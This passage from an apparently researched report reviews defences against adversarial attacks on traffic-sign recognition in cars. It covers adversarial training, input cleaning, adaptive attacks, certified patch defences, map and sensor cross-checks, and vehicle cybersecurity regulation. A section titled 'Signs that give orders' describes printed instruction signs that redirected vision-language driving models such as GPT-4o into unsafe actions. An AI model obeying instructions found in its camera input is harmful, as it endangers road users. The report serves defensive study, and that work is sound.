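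How easily drivers can switch the warning off probably matters too. Schwarzer's *Traffic sign recognition and ISA* describes how Tesla drivers can do this just by tapping the speed-limit symbol on the screen. The function comes back on at each start, so a driver who dislikes it has to switch it off again on every trip.

Better data on use should exist, because European Commission rules require manufacturers to report how much of the time or distance cars travel with intelligent speed assistance (ISA) on and off, and how often drivers override the displayed limit. Approval authorities had to pass on combined figures in July 2024 and at least every six months for the next two years. These figures can show how many drivers reject the system, but not whether they do so because it displayed a wrong limit.

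In judging attacks, it matters more whether drivers follow a wrong limit while the function is on. Large errors are often easy to recognise. One Hyundai owner told Which? that her car displayed 80 mph in a 30 mph zone, and one of the organisation's experts described cars indicating that he was 50 mph over the limit. Neither had much doubt that the car was wrong. A display of 40 mph in a 30 mph zone is more plausible, and a driver who missed the sign might accept it. An attacker who wants drivers to speed might therefore do better with a small error than with a large one. Figures on how many people switch the function off do not measure how often drivers accept such errors.

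### Why records could miss a deliberate attack

The preamble to the EU rules lists manipulated, vandalised and missing signs among the things that may confuse ISA. It gives this as a reason for keeping the driver responsible but cites no incident. In January 2020, Nassi and colleagues wrote that attacks of the kind they studied had not yet appeared outside research. Even if there are still no public reports of such attacks, that would be weak evidence that nobody has tried one.

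A driver would first have to suspect tampering. Someone who passes 20 speed-limit changes a day would see about two wrong limits in a car as accurate as the BMW in Thatcham's test and about five in one as accurate as the MG, so one more error caused by a sticker would not stand out. Projected light leaves no trace on the sign, and a road worker who finds a sticker will probably treat it as ordinary vandalism and remove it without checking how a car reads the sign.

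A car may not keep evidence that it misread a speed limit. To protect privacy, the European Commission's rules forbid intelligent speed assistance (ISA) from retaining data about individual occasions when a driver sped, beyond what the function itself or other laws require. Manufacturers must report figures on the system's use and overriding, but not on wrong limits or their causes. After a crash, investigators might therefore be unable to establish which limit the car displayed, or might have no reason to ask.

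If each attack had a 1% chance of being recognised and recorded, fifty independent attacks would leave no record about 60% of the time. The chance of discovery would be higher for an altered permanent sign that misled many cars for weeks, because complaints about the same place could accumulate. It would also be higher after a serious crash, when investigators are more likely to examine the sign. A lack of recorded attacks is therefore better evidence against frequent, serious attacks than against occasional tampering with minor effects.

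## Defences inside the recognition model

An altered sign may go unnoticed for weeks, so the surest protection would be a network that still reads it correctly. Researchers have tried to build one by changing how the network learns, cleaning the picture before the network reads it, and running the network on many partly covered copies of the picture. Most of this work concerns classifiers that receive a cropped picture of a sign. Outsiders cannot tell which of these defences, if any, production cars use.

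### Training on attacked signs

Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, write the goal of adversarial training, which adds altered pictures to the training set, as a minimum over the network's weights of a maximum over the attacker's changes:

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

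For a training picture x of a 35 sign with the correct label y, the inner part of the formula finds the change δ, no larger than ε, that gives the network's output f the highest loss L. The outer part then adjusts the weights θ to keep this worst-case loss low, on average, over all the training pictures. Adjusting the weights may make a different change the worst one, so the computer has to search again.

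For a deep network, nobody can solve the inner part exactly. The usual approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which applies the fast gradient sign method in many steps and trims the change back to the permitted size after each one. If this search misses a more harmful pattern, the network does not learn to withstand it.

The search greatly increases the computing needed for training. *Attributional Robustness Training using Input-Gradient Spatial Alignment* (2019) describes a typical set-up for GTSRB, the German collection, with seven search steps per picture and brightness changes limited to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Ordinary training needs one forward and one backward pass per picture. The search adds seven more of each, so training takes roughly eight times as much computing. *Building Robust Deep Neural Networks for Road Sign Detection* (2017) considered the attacked pictures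 too computationally demanding to make in large numbers and used adversarial training only to supplement another defence. However, a carmaker would do the extra computing during development, and the finished network is no larger and runs just as fast in the car.

The method prepares the network for only one kind of change. Wu and colleagues hardened networks this way and then attacked them with simulated versions of Eykholt and colleagues' stickers, using 40 stop signs from LISA, the American collection. The attacker had white-box access, and any wrong answer counted as a success for the attack. Most of the hardened networks did at best slightly better than an ordinary one. The best of them had trained in stages, with the limit on changes doubling from 4 to 16 brightness steps. It still read clean signs well, but under the stronger attacks it read fewer than half of the stickered signs correctly.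 Raising the limit to 32 made the network misread more than 90% of clean signs.

Wu and colleagues also tried randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy and takes the most common answer. With 1,000 copies per sign, the best version read just over 60% of the stickered signs correctly. That was better than adversarial training, but nearly 40 percentage points below the same version's accuracy on clean signs. Networks trained on LISA were also the easiest to fool in the comparison of test networks, so the same defences might do better with other training pictures.

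The hardened networks did much better against the kind of attack they had trained on, which suggests that the training worked but targeted the wrong attack. It had taught them to withstand faint changes spread over the whole picture, whereas a sticker makes a large change in a small area. Wu and colleagues therefore replaced the inner search with one that places a small rectangle anywhere in the picture and fills it with the most harmful pattern it can find. They report that networks trained on these rectangles were highly robust against the physical attacks in their study, including the stop-sign stickers. However, a rectangle is a poor model of a shadow or a beam of light, so the maker would still have to anticipate those attacks separately.

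Training for the expected change also helps when the change is natural, such as a difference in brightness. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) divided pictures from the ten largest GTSRB classes into dark and bright sets, and trained a model to turn dark pictures into realistic daylight ones. Ordinary classifiers were right about half the time in this test. Classifiers trained with the brightness model did 10% to 20% better, but still made many errors.

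Withstanding only the one-step fast gradient sign method is weak evidence that a defence works. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) tested this attack, with a step of 0.03, on a single AlexNet, an old and simple network design, without the voting between networks that the paper proposes as a defence. The attack reduced the network's accuracy on GTSRB by only 1.16%.

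### Cleaning the picture

A carmaker could also process the camera's picture before the network receives it, without changing the network. JPEG compression discards fine detail. Bit-depth reduction rounds each pixel to one of a few brightness levels. A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of the pixels around it. All three are based on the assumption that an attack depends on fine detail that isn't needed to read the number on the sign.

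*Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé, 2026) tested several such methods against simulated light, shadows and stickers. The table shows the results for one network, ResNet-18, on GTSRB. The first row is its accuracy without a defence, and the other rows are the percentage points each defence added or removed.

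| Defence | Clean signs | Light | Shadow | Stickers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0% | 75.8% | 61.4% | 50.4% |
| JPEG compression | −1.8 | −4.6 | −11.8 | +8.7 |
| Bit-depth reduction | 0.0 | −0.2 | −0.3 | −4.7 |
| Median filter | −4.8 | −7.5 | −12.8 | −5.8 |
| Random resizing and padding | −22.0 | −8.3 | −29.4 | +0.7 |

JPEG compression helped against stickers but made shadows considerably more harmful. The results also depended on the network. Under the sticker attack, bit-depth reduction lowered ResNet-18's score by 4.7 points but raised that of ViT-B/16, a newer type of network, by 9.0 points. The tests favoured the defences, because the researchers chose the best settings for each one and did not adapt the attacks to any of them.

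Other defences try to detect the sticker. Local gradient smoothing, for example, dampens areas where brightness changes abruptly, as it often does in a computed pattern, but black digits on a white sign also have abrupt edges. A defence that removes suspicious patches can also make the model miss genuine signs, as NutNet did in the tests with DiffSign's posters.

A detector can also raise an alarm without changing the image. Wu and colleagues point out that even perfect detection does not determine what the system should do next. If the car discards every suspicious speed-limit sign, an attacker can hide a real sign by making it look suspicious, which is easier than making the car read a particular number.

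### Attacks designed around the defence

Many cleaning and detection methods did well in their first tests and failed once somebody attacked them deliberately. An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence. In the notation used earlier for stickers, the attacker only has to put the cleaning step, C, inside the objective:

minimise J(θ, C(x + M·δ), t)

The search now favours patterns that still produce the target reading t after cleaning. If C blurs the picture, fine patterns score badly and the search moves towards coarse ones. Some cleaning steps, such as rounding to a few brightness levels, have no useful gradient, but the attacker can substitute a smooth function that behaves similarly. If the defence makes random changes, the attacker can average over them, just as physical attacks average over viewing angles. To evade a patch detector, the attacker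 can add a term that penalises patterns the detector would flag.

Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021) report in *PatchCleanser* that local gradient smoothing and another early patch defence were ineffective against an attacker who knew the algorithm and the network's parameters. They also list feature squeezing, the source of the bit-depth and median filters in the table, and defensive distillation among the defences that adaptive attacks defeated. Defensive distillation was preferred to adversarial training in the 2017 road-sign study because it required fewer resources.

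Adaptive evaluation assumes a more capable attacker than most cars are likely to face. An attacker who has never seen a car's software may not know that it compresses camera images, and a defence that makes attacks developed on other models less reliable would still stop some of them. But a maker who relies on attackers' ignorance has to keep the defence secret for as long as the cars are in use, and cannot estimate how much protection it gives.

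Even an honest adaptive test gives only an upper limit on robustness, because someone else may search harder for a successful attack. Xiang and colleagues showed this with their own defence on 1,000 ordinary photographs. Its accuracy fell from 77.2% when the attacker tried one patch position and 100 search steps to 69.9% with ten positions and 200 steps.

### A defence with a proof

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within stated bounds can change the output for a given picture. PatchCleanser provides such a proof for stickers. The proof holds for any pattern and position, even if the attacker knows everything about the defence, as long as the sticker is no larger than a size the defender chose in advance.

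The defence covers part of the picture with a blank square, or mask, and asks an ordinary classifier to read what remains. It repeats this with masks in different positions, which it chooses so that at least one of them must cover the whole sticker. For a picture n pixels wide, a sticker up to p pixels wide and k mask positions in each direction, the distance s between neighbouring positions and the width m of each mask are:

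s = (n − p + 1) / k, rounded up

m = p + s − 1

For a picture 224 pixels wide, a sticker 32 pixels wide (2% of the picture's area) and six mask positions in each direction, the spacing between masks, s, is 33 pixels and the mask width, m, is 64 pixels. Each of the 36 masks covers about 8% of the picture. Neighbouring masks overlap by 31 pixels, so a sticker that extends past the right edge of one mask fits entirely under the next.

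Suppose the picture shows a 35 mph sign, but an attacker has put a small sticker in the blank area below the digits that makes the classifier read 85. In the first round, the defence makes 36 copies of the picture, each with one mask. The classifier reads 35 in the copy whose mask covers the sticker. In another copy, the sticker is still visible, but the classifier happens to read 45. It reads 85 in the other 34 copies.

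If all 36 readings had agreed, the defence would have accepted the answer and stopped. Because they disagree, it runs a second round to test each minority reading, adding each of the 36 masks, one at a time, to the copy that produced that reading.

| First mask | Reading | Readings with a second mask | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers the sticker (1 copy) | 35 | 35 in all 36 | Accepted |
| Misses the sticker (1 copy) | 45 | 45 in 35, and 35 in the one that covers the sticker | Rejected |
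| Misses the sticker (34 copies) | 85 | Not tested | Majority, used only if no minority reading passes |

The defence outputs 35, even though 34 of the 36 first readings were 85. A simple majority vote would have given the attacker's answer.

The proof requires the classifier to read the clean sign as 35 under every possible pair of masks. The attacker then cannot make all the first readings agree on 85, because one mask covers the sticker and restores 35. A false minority reading cannot pass the second round, because one of the second masks also covers the sticker and produces a disagreement. The true reading always passes, because once the first mask has covered the sticker, every second mask is applied to an effectively clean sign. The defence therefore never falls back on the false majority.

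### What the certificate covers

A researcher certifies a clean test picture by checking that the model gives the correct label under every pair of masks. The certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that pass. It estimates how the defence would perform in use, but it cannot guarantee an individual reading on the road, because certification requires the correct label, which the car does not have.

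Xiang and colleagues did not test traffic signs, and their closest test was recognising single digits in photographs of house numbers. Their best version read 97.8% of clean digits correctly and certified 71.7% against a sticker covering 2.4% of the picture. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles, it certified 89.1% for the same sticker size. Digits may be harder to certify because a sticker can hide a stroke needed to recognise them, whereas a dog is still recognisable with its ear covered.

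Training on partly covered pictures greatly increased the share of house numbers that the network certified. Without it, the same network certified only 18.4% of them, and a ResNet certified 0.9%. A model that recognises speed-limit signs would probably need such training too.

The guarantee covers only stickers of the stated size and shape. The main results assume one square sticker, whereas Eykholt and colleagues used several. PatchCleanser can handle two stickers by using pairs of masks in each round, but on 500 CIFAR-10 pictures it certified only 76.6% against two stickers of 1% each, compared with 91.2% against one of 2%. The guarantee does not cover an advertising poster that imitates a sign, because the poster fills most of the cropped picture. It also does not cover an attack that stops the detector from finding the sign, since the classifier then receives no picture.

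Processing time is another obstacle. On the graphics card that Xiang and colleagues used, an undefended network took 17 milliseconds per picture and the defended one took up to 672. A car at 50 km/h travels more than 9 metres in 672 milliseconds. Using only four masks reduced the time to 79 milliseconds, but certified accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, fell from 62% to 44%. Xiang and colleagues suggest checking only some of the video frames, or reading the masked copies in parallel on several processors, but a car's computer may have little capacity to spare for either. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which extends the approach to pictures with several labels, still describes PatchCleanser as the state of the art for pictures with one.

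### The stroke that no model can recover

Some of the uncertified digits could become certifiable with a better network or more masks, but others could not. If a sticker covers both openings on the left side of the 3, a 35 sign and an 85 sign can look exactly the same. A classifier gives the same answer to identical pictures, so whatever its size or training, it must be wrong about at least one of the two signs.

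The sticker can be small. On a sign measuring 61 by 76 centimetres, with digits 25 centimetres tall, a strip of 20 by 4 centimetres would cover both openings but only 1.7% of the sign. A square sticker of the same area, about 9 centimetres on each side, could cover only one opening. A certificate for square stickers of that area might therefore be possible for both signs, but a certificate for every shape of sticker with that area would not.

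PatchCleanser reaches its limit sooner because its masks are larger than the stickers they must cover. With the settings above, each mask is 64 pixels wide. If the 3 is 60 pixels wide and 100 tall, two masks can cover it completely and leave only the 5, which could belong to 35, 45, 55 or 65. The condition for the proof then fails, even if a real attacker would have used a small sticker in a corner. Using more masks would help, because each could be smaller. For a sticker 10 pixels wide, increasing the number of mask positions in each direction from six to 20 would reduce the required mask width from 45 pixels to 20, but would increase the first round from 36 readings to 400.

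McAfee's strip of tape would cover only about 0.2% of a sign this size and not close the openings, so a classifier with small enough masks could in principle be certified against it.

### Learning from descriptions of signs

In August 2026, MohajerAnsari and colleagues published LAMDA, a defence that tries to teach the network what a sign looks like using descriptions in words. It uses a vision-language model, which processes pictures and text together, but only during training.

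The researchers first had such a model describe the training pictures of each class. A typical description is "White sign, red border, number 50". A second model converted the descriptions, and separately the names of the classes, into lists of numbers that place similar meanings close together. These lists stay fixed while the sign classifier learns from clean pictures, with a loss made of three parts:

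L = L(label) + λ · L(description) + μ · L(name)

The first part is the ordinary loss for a wrong label. The second pulls the network's internal representation of a picture towards the description of the correct sign and away from those of other signs. The third uses the similarity between class names as a softer target, so the network also learns which signs are related. The best results came with λ and μ both set to 1. After training, the researchers discard the descriptions and everything connected with them, so the classifier runs at its normal speed.

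LAMDA improved accuracy under all three attacks, on both GTSRB and LISA, for all four networks in the study. None of the nine other defences did so, although some beat LAMDA in particular cases. JPEG compression, for example, improved ResNet-18's accuracy against stickers on GTSRB by twice as much. The study allowed only clean training pictures, which ruled out adversarial training, the most widely used defence.

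The improvements varied widely. For ResNet-18 on GTSRB, accuracy under shadows rose from 61.4% to 73.9%, but accuracy under stickers rose only from 50.4% to 54.8%, so the network still misread almost half of those signs. Accuracy on clean GTSRB signs rose to 99.99% for all four networks. That result needs independent confirmation, because it would mean about one error on the usual test set of 12,630 pictures, far fewer than the winning committee made in the original competition.

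A control experiment supports the idea that the language matters. Training with sign descriptions raised accuracy under shadows 12.5 points above that of ordinary training, but when the researchers replaced the descriptions with irrelevant text, accuracy fell 6.4 points below it. The study does not report a separate result for speed-limit signs. Names such as "speed limit 50" and "speed limit 80" are nearly the same, so the third part of the loss may teach the network to treat these signs as similar, when a driver needs it to distinguish them.

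For a physical test, the team attached two printed bars to a real 35 mph sign, covering about 19% of its surface. They photographed it from four distances between 0.76 and 4.58 metres and had each of the four networks read the photographs. The networks got 6 of the 16 readings right with ordinary training and 12 right with LAMDA.

The result is encouraging, but weaker than a doubling of accuracy suggests. The 16 readings come from one sign at four distances, so they are not independent trials. Even if they were, two equally good methods would show a difference this large by chance about 7% of the time. The distances were also short; a car at 50 km/h covers 4.58 metres in a third of a second.

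The tests on stored images also gave attackers no chance to adapt to the defence. MohajerAnsari and colleagues computed every attack on one of the two usual test networks, GTSRB-CNN or LISA-CNN, and then tested the defended networks on the same images. The results therefore measure resistance to transferred attacks, which is relevant to a car whose software the attacker cannot inspect. They do not show what happens when an attacker computes a pattern on a network trained with LAMDA, which is possible because the code is public. The researchers leave such attacks to future work, and the history of earlier defences is a reason to wait for those results before relying on the method.

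### Signs that give orders

MohajerAnsari and colleagues developed LAMDA partly because vision-language models had resisted attacks on pictures that they had not seen in training. Putting such a model in the car could create another risk, even if it seems simpler, because a model that understands text can also act on it. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) showed that a printed sign can work as a command.

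Researchers tested DriveLM, an experimental driving system that asks a vision-language model a series of questions about the car's camera images and then chooses an action, such as stopping or turning. The attacker adds a sign with a short instruction to the scene. An automated search chooses the sign's wording and colours using only the model's answers. In one scene with pedestrians crossing, a sign reading "Proceed" failed in one colour scheme and worked in another.

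On street scenes not used to design the signs, DriveLM with OpenAI's GPT-4o chose the attacker's action 82% of the time, compared with 2% without a sign. With InternVL2.5, a smaller model with public weights, the figures were 51% and 33%. The team also put printed signs in front of a small robot car whose path was blocked by another robot. GPT-4o ordered the car to proceed in 88% of cases when the sign was on the other robot and in 93% when it stood to the side, compared with 4% without a sign. In one case, the model's explanation mentioned the risk of a collision but took "PROCEED ONWARD" to mean that moving forward was safe.

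None of these signs showed a speed limit, and the researchers tested no production car. Both models date from 2024, so current ones may respond differently. The robot test used no sign as its baseline, rather than a sign with harmless text. In a separate test on DriveLM, though, the attack's success rate against GPT-4o fell from 84% to 58% when the wording was poorly chosen, so the words account for part of the effect.

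In this attack, the model reads the text correctly but wrongly treats it as authoritative, much as a car responds to a phantom speed limit on a billboard. Adversarial training against stickers would not address this. A classifier trained with LAMDA is not vulnerable to this attack, because it can only choose from a fixed list of signs and contains no language model after training. It could still misread a 35, but it could not act on an instruction to turn left.

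Burbano and colleagues propose defences without testing them. A filter could remove text from the picture, but the car could not then follow a road worker's handwritten sign. Accepting only authenticated instructions works in a closed setting such as a home, but not on a public street, where a car has to respond to strangers. They conclude that the system has to judge whether an instruction fits the surroundings and the task, which is a harder problem than reading the sign.

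## Checks elsewhere in the car, and official rules

Even if the network reads a 35 sign as 85, the car does not have to act on that number. Other software can compare it with the car's other data, and the car can limit its response if the number seems doubtful. Hamon and Junklewitz expect that conventional safeguards can offset some weaknesses of AI components, but will add expense or make the system less useful. Carmakers publish little about which checks they use. Each of the checks below can stop some attacks but may also reject or delay some genuine limits.

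| Check | Attack it can stop | Genuine limit it may reject or delay |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with a map | An altered or hidden permanent sign | A new or temporary limit |
| Agreement over frames | An image that appears for a fraction of a second | A sign that a lorry hides for most of the approach |
| Plausibility for the road type | A 35 altered to 85 in a town | An unusual but lawful limit |
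| Other sensors | A projection with no board behind it | A sign in an unusual place or on an unusual mounting |
| Cap on automatic speed increases | Strong acceleration after a falsely high limit | A large increase at the edge of a town |
| Confirmation by the driver | A false limit that the driver notices | A correct limit that the driver ignores |

### When the camera and the map disagree

Suppose tape on a 35 mph sign on an urban road makes a car's camera read 85, while the map correctly gives 35. The car adopts 85 if it always uses the camera reading when the two disagree, but keeps 35 if it always uses the map.

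Later, the car reaches a road with a mapped limit of 70, where roadworks have brought a temporary limit of 50. The camera reads the new sign correctly, so a car that always uses the camera's reading has the right limit, but one that always uses the map would pass the workers at 70. Always using the same source therefore gives the wrong limit on one of these two roads.

Taking the lower number would work on both roads, but it would keep an outdated 30 after the authorities raised the limit to 40, and it would let an attacker slow traffic by making a 70 look like a 20.

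A more flexible rule compares two explanations for the disagreement, a real change of limit and a misreading:

odds that the new limit is real ≈ P(the limit has changed to the number read) / P(the camera misreads the mapped limit as that number)

The rates in this example are invented. If one in a million urban 35 limits has changed to 85, and the camera misreads one 35 in 10,000 as 85, a misreading is 100 times as likely as a real change, so the rule rejects the 85. If one in 100 roads with a mapped limit of 70 has a temporary limit of 50, and the camera misreads one 70 in 1,000 as 50, a real change is ten times as likely as a misreading, so the rule accepts the 50.

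Misreading rates from ordinary driving do not account for an attacker, who can choose a believable number. Authorities sometimes raise a limit from 30 to 40, so the car might accept a 30 sign altered to read 40. The check rules out the largest errors, but an attacker can still cause smaller ones.

### Keeping the stored limit current

A car could also compare a sign with old photographs of it. *Time Traveling to Defend Against Adversarial Example Attacks in Image Classification* (Etim, 2024) tested this with Google Street View. The method uses the car's position to find three earlier pictures of the sign, classifies them along with the current one, and takes the majority answer. None of the five American signs tested showed a speed limit. Shadows added by computer made the LISA-CNN classifier misread all five. The vote corrected all five errors, while training the network on shadowed pictures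 corrected only two.

The voting rule made the perfect score almost automatic. The network read all 15 old pictures correctly, so the correct answer had three of the four votes whatever the current picture showed. After a real change from 30 to 50, the old limit would win by the same three votes to one. The new limit could not win until two of the three old pictures showed it, and the pictures in the test were between 8 and 33 months apart. Etim acknowledges this problem and suggests that the car could issue a warning when the answers differ.

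Connected cars could update a map much faster. *Assessing the Impact of Fleet Size on Crowdsourced Mapping* (Badibanga Kalenda, Bonnifait and Mittet, 2026) describes a system in which one car reports a change and a server then has every car entering the area upload what it detects. The server keeps collecting these detections until confidence is high enough to send all cars a new map. The first cars to pass a temporary sign still have to rely on their cameras.

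The researchers simulated fleets of 5 to 50 cars. They assumed that a typical camera misses 10% of signs and correctly identifies 95% of those it detects. If errors are independent, a majority vote among the cars soon corrects them. The chance that at least three of five cars misidentify the same sign is about 0.1%.

A sticker may violate that assumption by causing the same error in every car of one model. If those cars are in the majority, the server could add the false limit to the map and send it to cars whose cameras read the sign correctly. Requiring reports from several makes of car would reduce this risk. In the four-car tests, the two altered signs that worked fooled only one of the cars.

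A map also helps only if the car's estimated position is accurate. A small error can place the car on a parallel road with a different limit, and an attacker can cause errors by transmitting false satellite signals. *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) proposes checking the satellite position against front-camera images and the car's measured speed, acceleration and turning. This could expose a false turn, or a position that stays fixed while the car moves. An attacker would then have to falsify the camera and motion data too before a false position could defeat the map.

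### Agreement over frames, and the car's memory

Checks across frames work well against ordinary mistakes. *Modular Traffic Sign Recognition applied to on-vehicle real-time visual detection* (2009) describes an early system that validated each sign before reporting it. On French recordings with 281 speed-limit signs, none of which had been altered, it reported a wrong number for fewer than 1%.

Computed patterns can produce the same error in frame after frame. In drive-by tests reported in *Rogue Signs* (2018), an earlier paper from the DARTS team, the share of frames with a detected sign that received the attacker's chosen label ranged from 57% for logos to 96% for altered traffic signs. A majority vote across those frames would have accepted the attacker's label for every kind of poster. Requiring 80% agreement would have rejected the logos, but also any genuine sign that the car read correctly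 in fewer than 80% of frames.

A minimum viewing time can stop the split-second billboard images that fooled a Tesla. An attacker could show the image for longer, but drivers would be more likely to notice it. The carmaker cannot set the minimum very high, because a sign that is legible from 50 metres stays in view for only 1.4 seconds at 130 km/h.

Wang and colleagues found that three of four production cars keep detected signs in memory. This makes hiding attacks harder, because they must succeed throughout the car's approach to the sign, but it makes appearing attacks easier, because they need to succeed only once.

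The manufacturer could require the car to read a sign more than once before storing it. In the earlier example, the car has five independent chances to read the sign as it approaches, a sticker hides the sign in 80% of them, and a poster produces a false reading in 20%.

| Readings needed to store a sign | Hiding attack succeeds | Appearing attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| One | 33% | 67% |
| Two | 74% | 26% |

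The second reading makes the poster much less effective and the sticker much more effective. A maker could instead have the car store a lower limit after one reading but a higher one only after several. This would make it harder to trick the car into speeding, but a single reading could still make it store a falsely low limit.

Cars with several cameras can also compare the cameras' views. *AD²* (2026) describes a detector for research driving systems that looks for inconsistencies between three overlapping cameras and from one moment to the next. This check is better suited to attacks that tamper with one camera's image than to a sticker on a real sign, because every camera records the sticker in the same place on the sign.

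### Plausible numbers and other sensors

The simplest plausibility check compares each reading with a list of lawful limits. A British list would have excluded the 100 mph readings that Thatcham saw in Britain, and a list for urban roads would have excluded the 85 mph reading from the taped sign. A list for the whole United States would not have excluded that reading, because a toll road in Texas has an 85 mph limit. The check therefore needs the road type, which usually comes from the map.

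Believable numbers pass this check. In *bAdvertisement*, the study of printed advertisements, the researchers chose a lottery poster because its winning numbers already looked like speed limits. They changed a 35 to a 30 because the Mobileye unit recognised 30 km/h but not 35. Both 30 and the 50 already on the poster are ordinary urban limits. To reject them, the car would have to recognise that they were part of an advertisement.

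Radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, can help establish whether a solid object is where the camera sees a sign, but they cannot normally read the printed number. A sticker leaves the board and pole intact, so these sensors would confirm that a real sign was there. The same is true of many attacks with light. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026), a survey of attacks on vehicle vision, describes an experiment in which a mirror reflected sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign and a network read it as 80.

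A car with more sensors will not necessarily use them to overrule the camera. A Tesla Model X with radar and ultrasonic sensors braked from 18 to 14 mph for a pedestrian projected onto the road. Nassi and colleagues suspect that the car follows a "better safe than sorry" policy, acting on the camera even when the other sensors detect nothing. This makes sense for pedestrians, because ignoring a real one could be fatal. The case for it is weaker when the camera reads a higher speed limit than the current one, because waiting for confirmation would delay the driver only slightly.

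Attackers can also target systems that combine sensors. Gupta and Passerone describe the frustum attack, which adds false lidar points that remain consistent with the camera's picture. Its developers tested it on five models that combined the two sensors in three ways. The attack concerns objects rather than the numbers on signs, but it is a reason not to treat agreement between sensors as proof.

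### The phantom detector

Nassi and colleagues designed a detector, called GhostBusters, for images that look like road signs but are not real ones. It uses only the camera. Four small neural networks each examine one aspect of the picture:

- **Context:** whether a sign belongs in these surroundings. The network receives the area around the sign, with the sign itself blanked out.
- **Surface:** whether the face looks like a real sign, without bricks or leaves showing through.
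- **Light:** whether the brightness is unusual, since a projected sign often gives off more light than a painted one reflects.
- **Depth:** how parts of the scene shift between frames as the car moves, which depends on their distance.

A fifth network combines the results and decides whether the sign is real. Processing a sign took 1.2 milliseconds on a desktop graphics card, far less than the 672 milliseconds PatchCleanser could take.

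Nassi and colleagues drove through city streets at night to film real signs, then filmed phantoms projected onto nine surfaces. They used 20,432 pictures from these drives for training and 5,108 for testing. They report that the detector caught 99.4% of phantoms without rejecting any real signs. A single network trained for the same task caught 97.6%. Adding the detector to seven sign-recognition models cut the phantoms' average success rate from about 90% to below 1%.

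The researchers adjusted the decision threshold so that the test produced no false alarms, which makes that result less certain than it sounds. Even without that adjustment, a limited test could miss a small error rate. If half the test pictures showed real signs and were independent, a false-alarm rate as high as 0.12% would be consistent with the result. At that rate, for a driver who passed 20 speed-limit signs a day, the check would reject a genuine sign about every six weeks. Pictures of the same sign are not independent, so the rate could be higher.

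The test conditions were also narrow. The phantoms were projections at night, and the test pictures came from the same drives as the training pictures. The detector might reject some real signs, because electronic speed-limit signs give off light as phantoms do, and a sign on a roadworks trailer may stand in an unusual place. The light and surface networks may fail to flag a printed advertisement, because it reflects daylight normally and has a smooth surface. Depth may not help either, because real signs are also flat.

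Nassi and colleagues also tried eight white-box attacks on the detector. The combined system's accuracy was on average more than 50% higher than that of any single network under attack. This supports using several networks, but does not show how many attacks still succeeded. The researchers argue that deceiving all four networks at once is difficult because an attacker controls the projected pixels but not the wall, the headlights or the surroundings. That argument is sound for projections, but weaker for a screen or poster whose position and surface the attacker can choose.

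### Limiting what the car does

A carmaker can also reduce the consequences of a wrong reading without detecting the error. For example, if the cruise control could raise its set speed by no more than 10 mph based on the camera alone, the taped sign would raise it from 35 to 45 mph instead of 85. The car would still be speeding, but the driver would have more time to notice.

The cap would also delay genuine increases. When a driver leaves a town in Germany, the limit commonly rises from 50 to 100 km/h, and the driver would have to approve part of that increase. An attacker could try to get around the cap by altering several signs in a row, each raising the limit a little. To prevent this, the car should measure the increase from the last limit that the map or driver confirmed, not from the last sign it read. The cap would not protect against a falsely low limit.

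Requiring the driver to confirm every new speed is stricter, but it only works if the driver sees the number and separately decides to accept it. In McAfee's test, the driver's tap on the lever started the cruise control but did not confirm the set speed of 85.

Most drivers would probably reject a proposed limit of 85 on an urban road, but a driver used to confirming correct limits might also confirm a smaller error. Confirmation also does not protect against a hidden sign, because the car has no new limit to propose. Researchers do not appear to have measured how well either a cap or confirmation works against altered signs.

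A carmaker that introduced a strict cap might also lose points under Euro NCAP's 2026 protocol, which rewards cruise controls that follow the displayed limit.

### What approval requires

The main international rule on vehicle cybersecurity is *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). It requires the manufacturer to assess risks, take proportionate measures and test whether those measures work, but it does not prescribe a test with altered road signs. The approval authority checks the documents and tests a sample of the measures on a vehicle, concentrating on risks rated high in the assessment.

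It is unclear whether the regulation covers altered signs. The regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components", and a sticker on a sign does not alter the car's electronics. But it defines a threat broadly, as a potential cause of an unwanted incident that may harm a system or person. Manufacturers must consider the threats on its list and any "other relevant threats". Hamon and Junklewitz treat attacks on sign recognition as a subject for cybersecurity risk assessment, which supports the broader reading.

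Even under that reading, a manufacturer may rate the risk as low. Hamon and Junklewitz describe risk as the likelihood of an event multiplied by its impact, and a manufacturer could cite their difficulty in making working stickers as evidence that attacks are unlikely. The authority might then never test for them. Approval under the regulation is therefore not evidence that a car withstands altered signs.

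The rules on monitoring may matter more once a weakness is known. UNECE requires manufacturers to watch for new vulnerabilities in cars already on the road and to mitigate those that need a response "within a reasonable timeframe". Manufacturers must also log data that helps analyse attacks. If a manufacturer treats altered signs as a cyber threat, these logs could preserve some of the evidence that ISA systems do not normally keep.

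Under the rules, these duties continue after production ends. In a document listed by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, Germany asked in May 2026 for guidance on the duties' legal basis and on what happens when a manufacturer stops operating. The answer matters for sign recognition because cars often stay in use for many years after their model goes out of production.

Which of two technical standards applies depends on the cause of the problem. ISO 21434 covers vehicle cybersecurity, and the UK approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, notes in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* (2026) that the standard's requirements correspond closely to those of Regulation 155. ISO 21448 covers hazards from a system that works as designed but is not good enough for the situation, such as a camera that misreads a dirty sign, and it excludes cybersecurity threats.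 It therefore covers tape that ends up on a sign by accident, while tape placed to deceive cars falls under ISO 21434, if it is covered at all. A carmaker could usefully test both cases together, since the camera receives the same picture. Regulation 155 mentions an earlier version of ISO 21448 only as an example of what approval staff should know about.

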